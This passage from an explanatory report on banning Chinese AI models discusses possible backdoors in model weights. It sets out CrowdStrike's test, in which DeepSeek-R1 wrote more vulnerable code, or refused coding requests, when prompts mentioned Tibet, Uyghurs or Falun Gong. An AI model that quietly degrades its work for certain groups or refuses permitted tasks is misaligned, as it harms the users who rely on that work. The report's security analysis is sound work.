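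The remaining concern is hidden behaviour in the weights, which could cause harm even when an agency runs the model on its own machines. The notice supports its warning by citing research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but these don't show whether the weights contain a backdoor. Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in any widely used model, Chinese or otherwise. The best-known evidence of odd behaviour in DeepSeek's weights comes from a test of the code the model writes.

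### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the American security company's experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. The researchers ran the open-weight model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 variations of the model's standing instructions. For example, they might tell the model that the code was for a bank, or for a bank in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the task.

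They sent each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no added details in its instructions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

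The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers changed both the place and the kind of customer. Some of the increase could therefore come from the words "industrial control system". A fairer comparison would be with the same system in the United States, but CrowdStrike gives no figure for that.

Chance could also explain part of the increase. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 for a baseline of the same size. If the added words made no difference, an increase this large would still appear in between 1 and 2% of comparisons, or roughly two of the 120 or so variations. The broader pattern is more convincing, because chance alone should not favour subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also showed the pattern, often more strongly.

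In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The model built a working site with a login form, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. It sometimes worked out a detailed plan before refusing. The researchers had added no filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

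CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply could have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association might then have affected the code it writes. Researchers have seen similar effects in other models, which behaved badly in other areas after being trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

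If this explanation is right, DeepSeek-R1's reaction to Tibet is closer to a natural Trojan than a backdoor. It would also be of little use to a saboteur, because it would produce ordinary results most of the time, whereas Mada's Linux backdoor worked every time. Whatever the cause, a programmer in Tibet still gets less secure code.

Political influence on models also occurs outside China. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's result alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company.

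### Judging a model by its origin

The best argument for excluding suppliers by country is that no scan can prove a model clean, so it is reasonable to consider who made it and who could put pressure on them. A foreign intelligence service also has more reason to target a ministry than a household, and the patience to wait for a backdoor to become useful. A ministry that gives up one model can usually find another that does the same job. The bill's sponsor, John Moolenaar, made the political version of this argument in TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*, saying that government systems "cannot be powered by tools built to serve authoritarian interests".

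China rejects this reasoning. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. The objection is somewhat persuasive about the weights, because the American order cites no backdoor in them, but less so about data, because DeepSeek's hosted service sends users' questions to China.

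A practical objection to banning Chinese models is that checking where a component comes from would have done little to prevent most of the attacks known so far. The criminals who compromised LiteLLM used the project's own publishing token, and police arrested two suspects in Australia. The fake Privacy Filter imitated an American company. A ban on Chinese models would have stopped neither attack, and an agency that treated all other models as safe could be worse off than one that checked every model.

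It can also be hard to tell where a model comes from. The smaller model in CrowdStrike's test started as Llama, from the American company Meta, and was then trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its name includes both "DeepSeek" and "llama", but anyone who republishes it can rename it. The American order probably covers it, as a product developed using DeepSeek, but an agency would first have to find out how it was made. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the order's breadth raises questions about software provenance, and that such requirements need to be clear and technically enforceable.

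A ban based on origin therefore depends on the kind of record the European approach requires. If every supplier had to list the model in its product and the models it was derived from, an agency could find the declared uses of DeepSeek. It would still miss suppliers that lied. It would also miss ordinary code that programmers wrote with DeepSeek's help, because such code carries no reliable mark of its origin.
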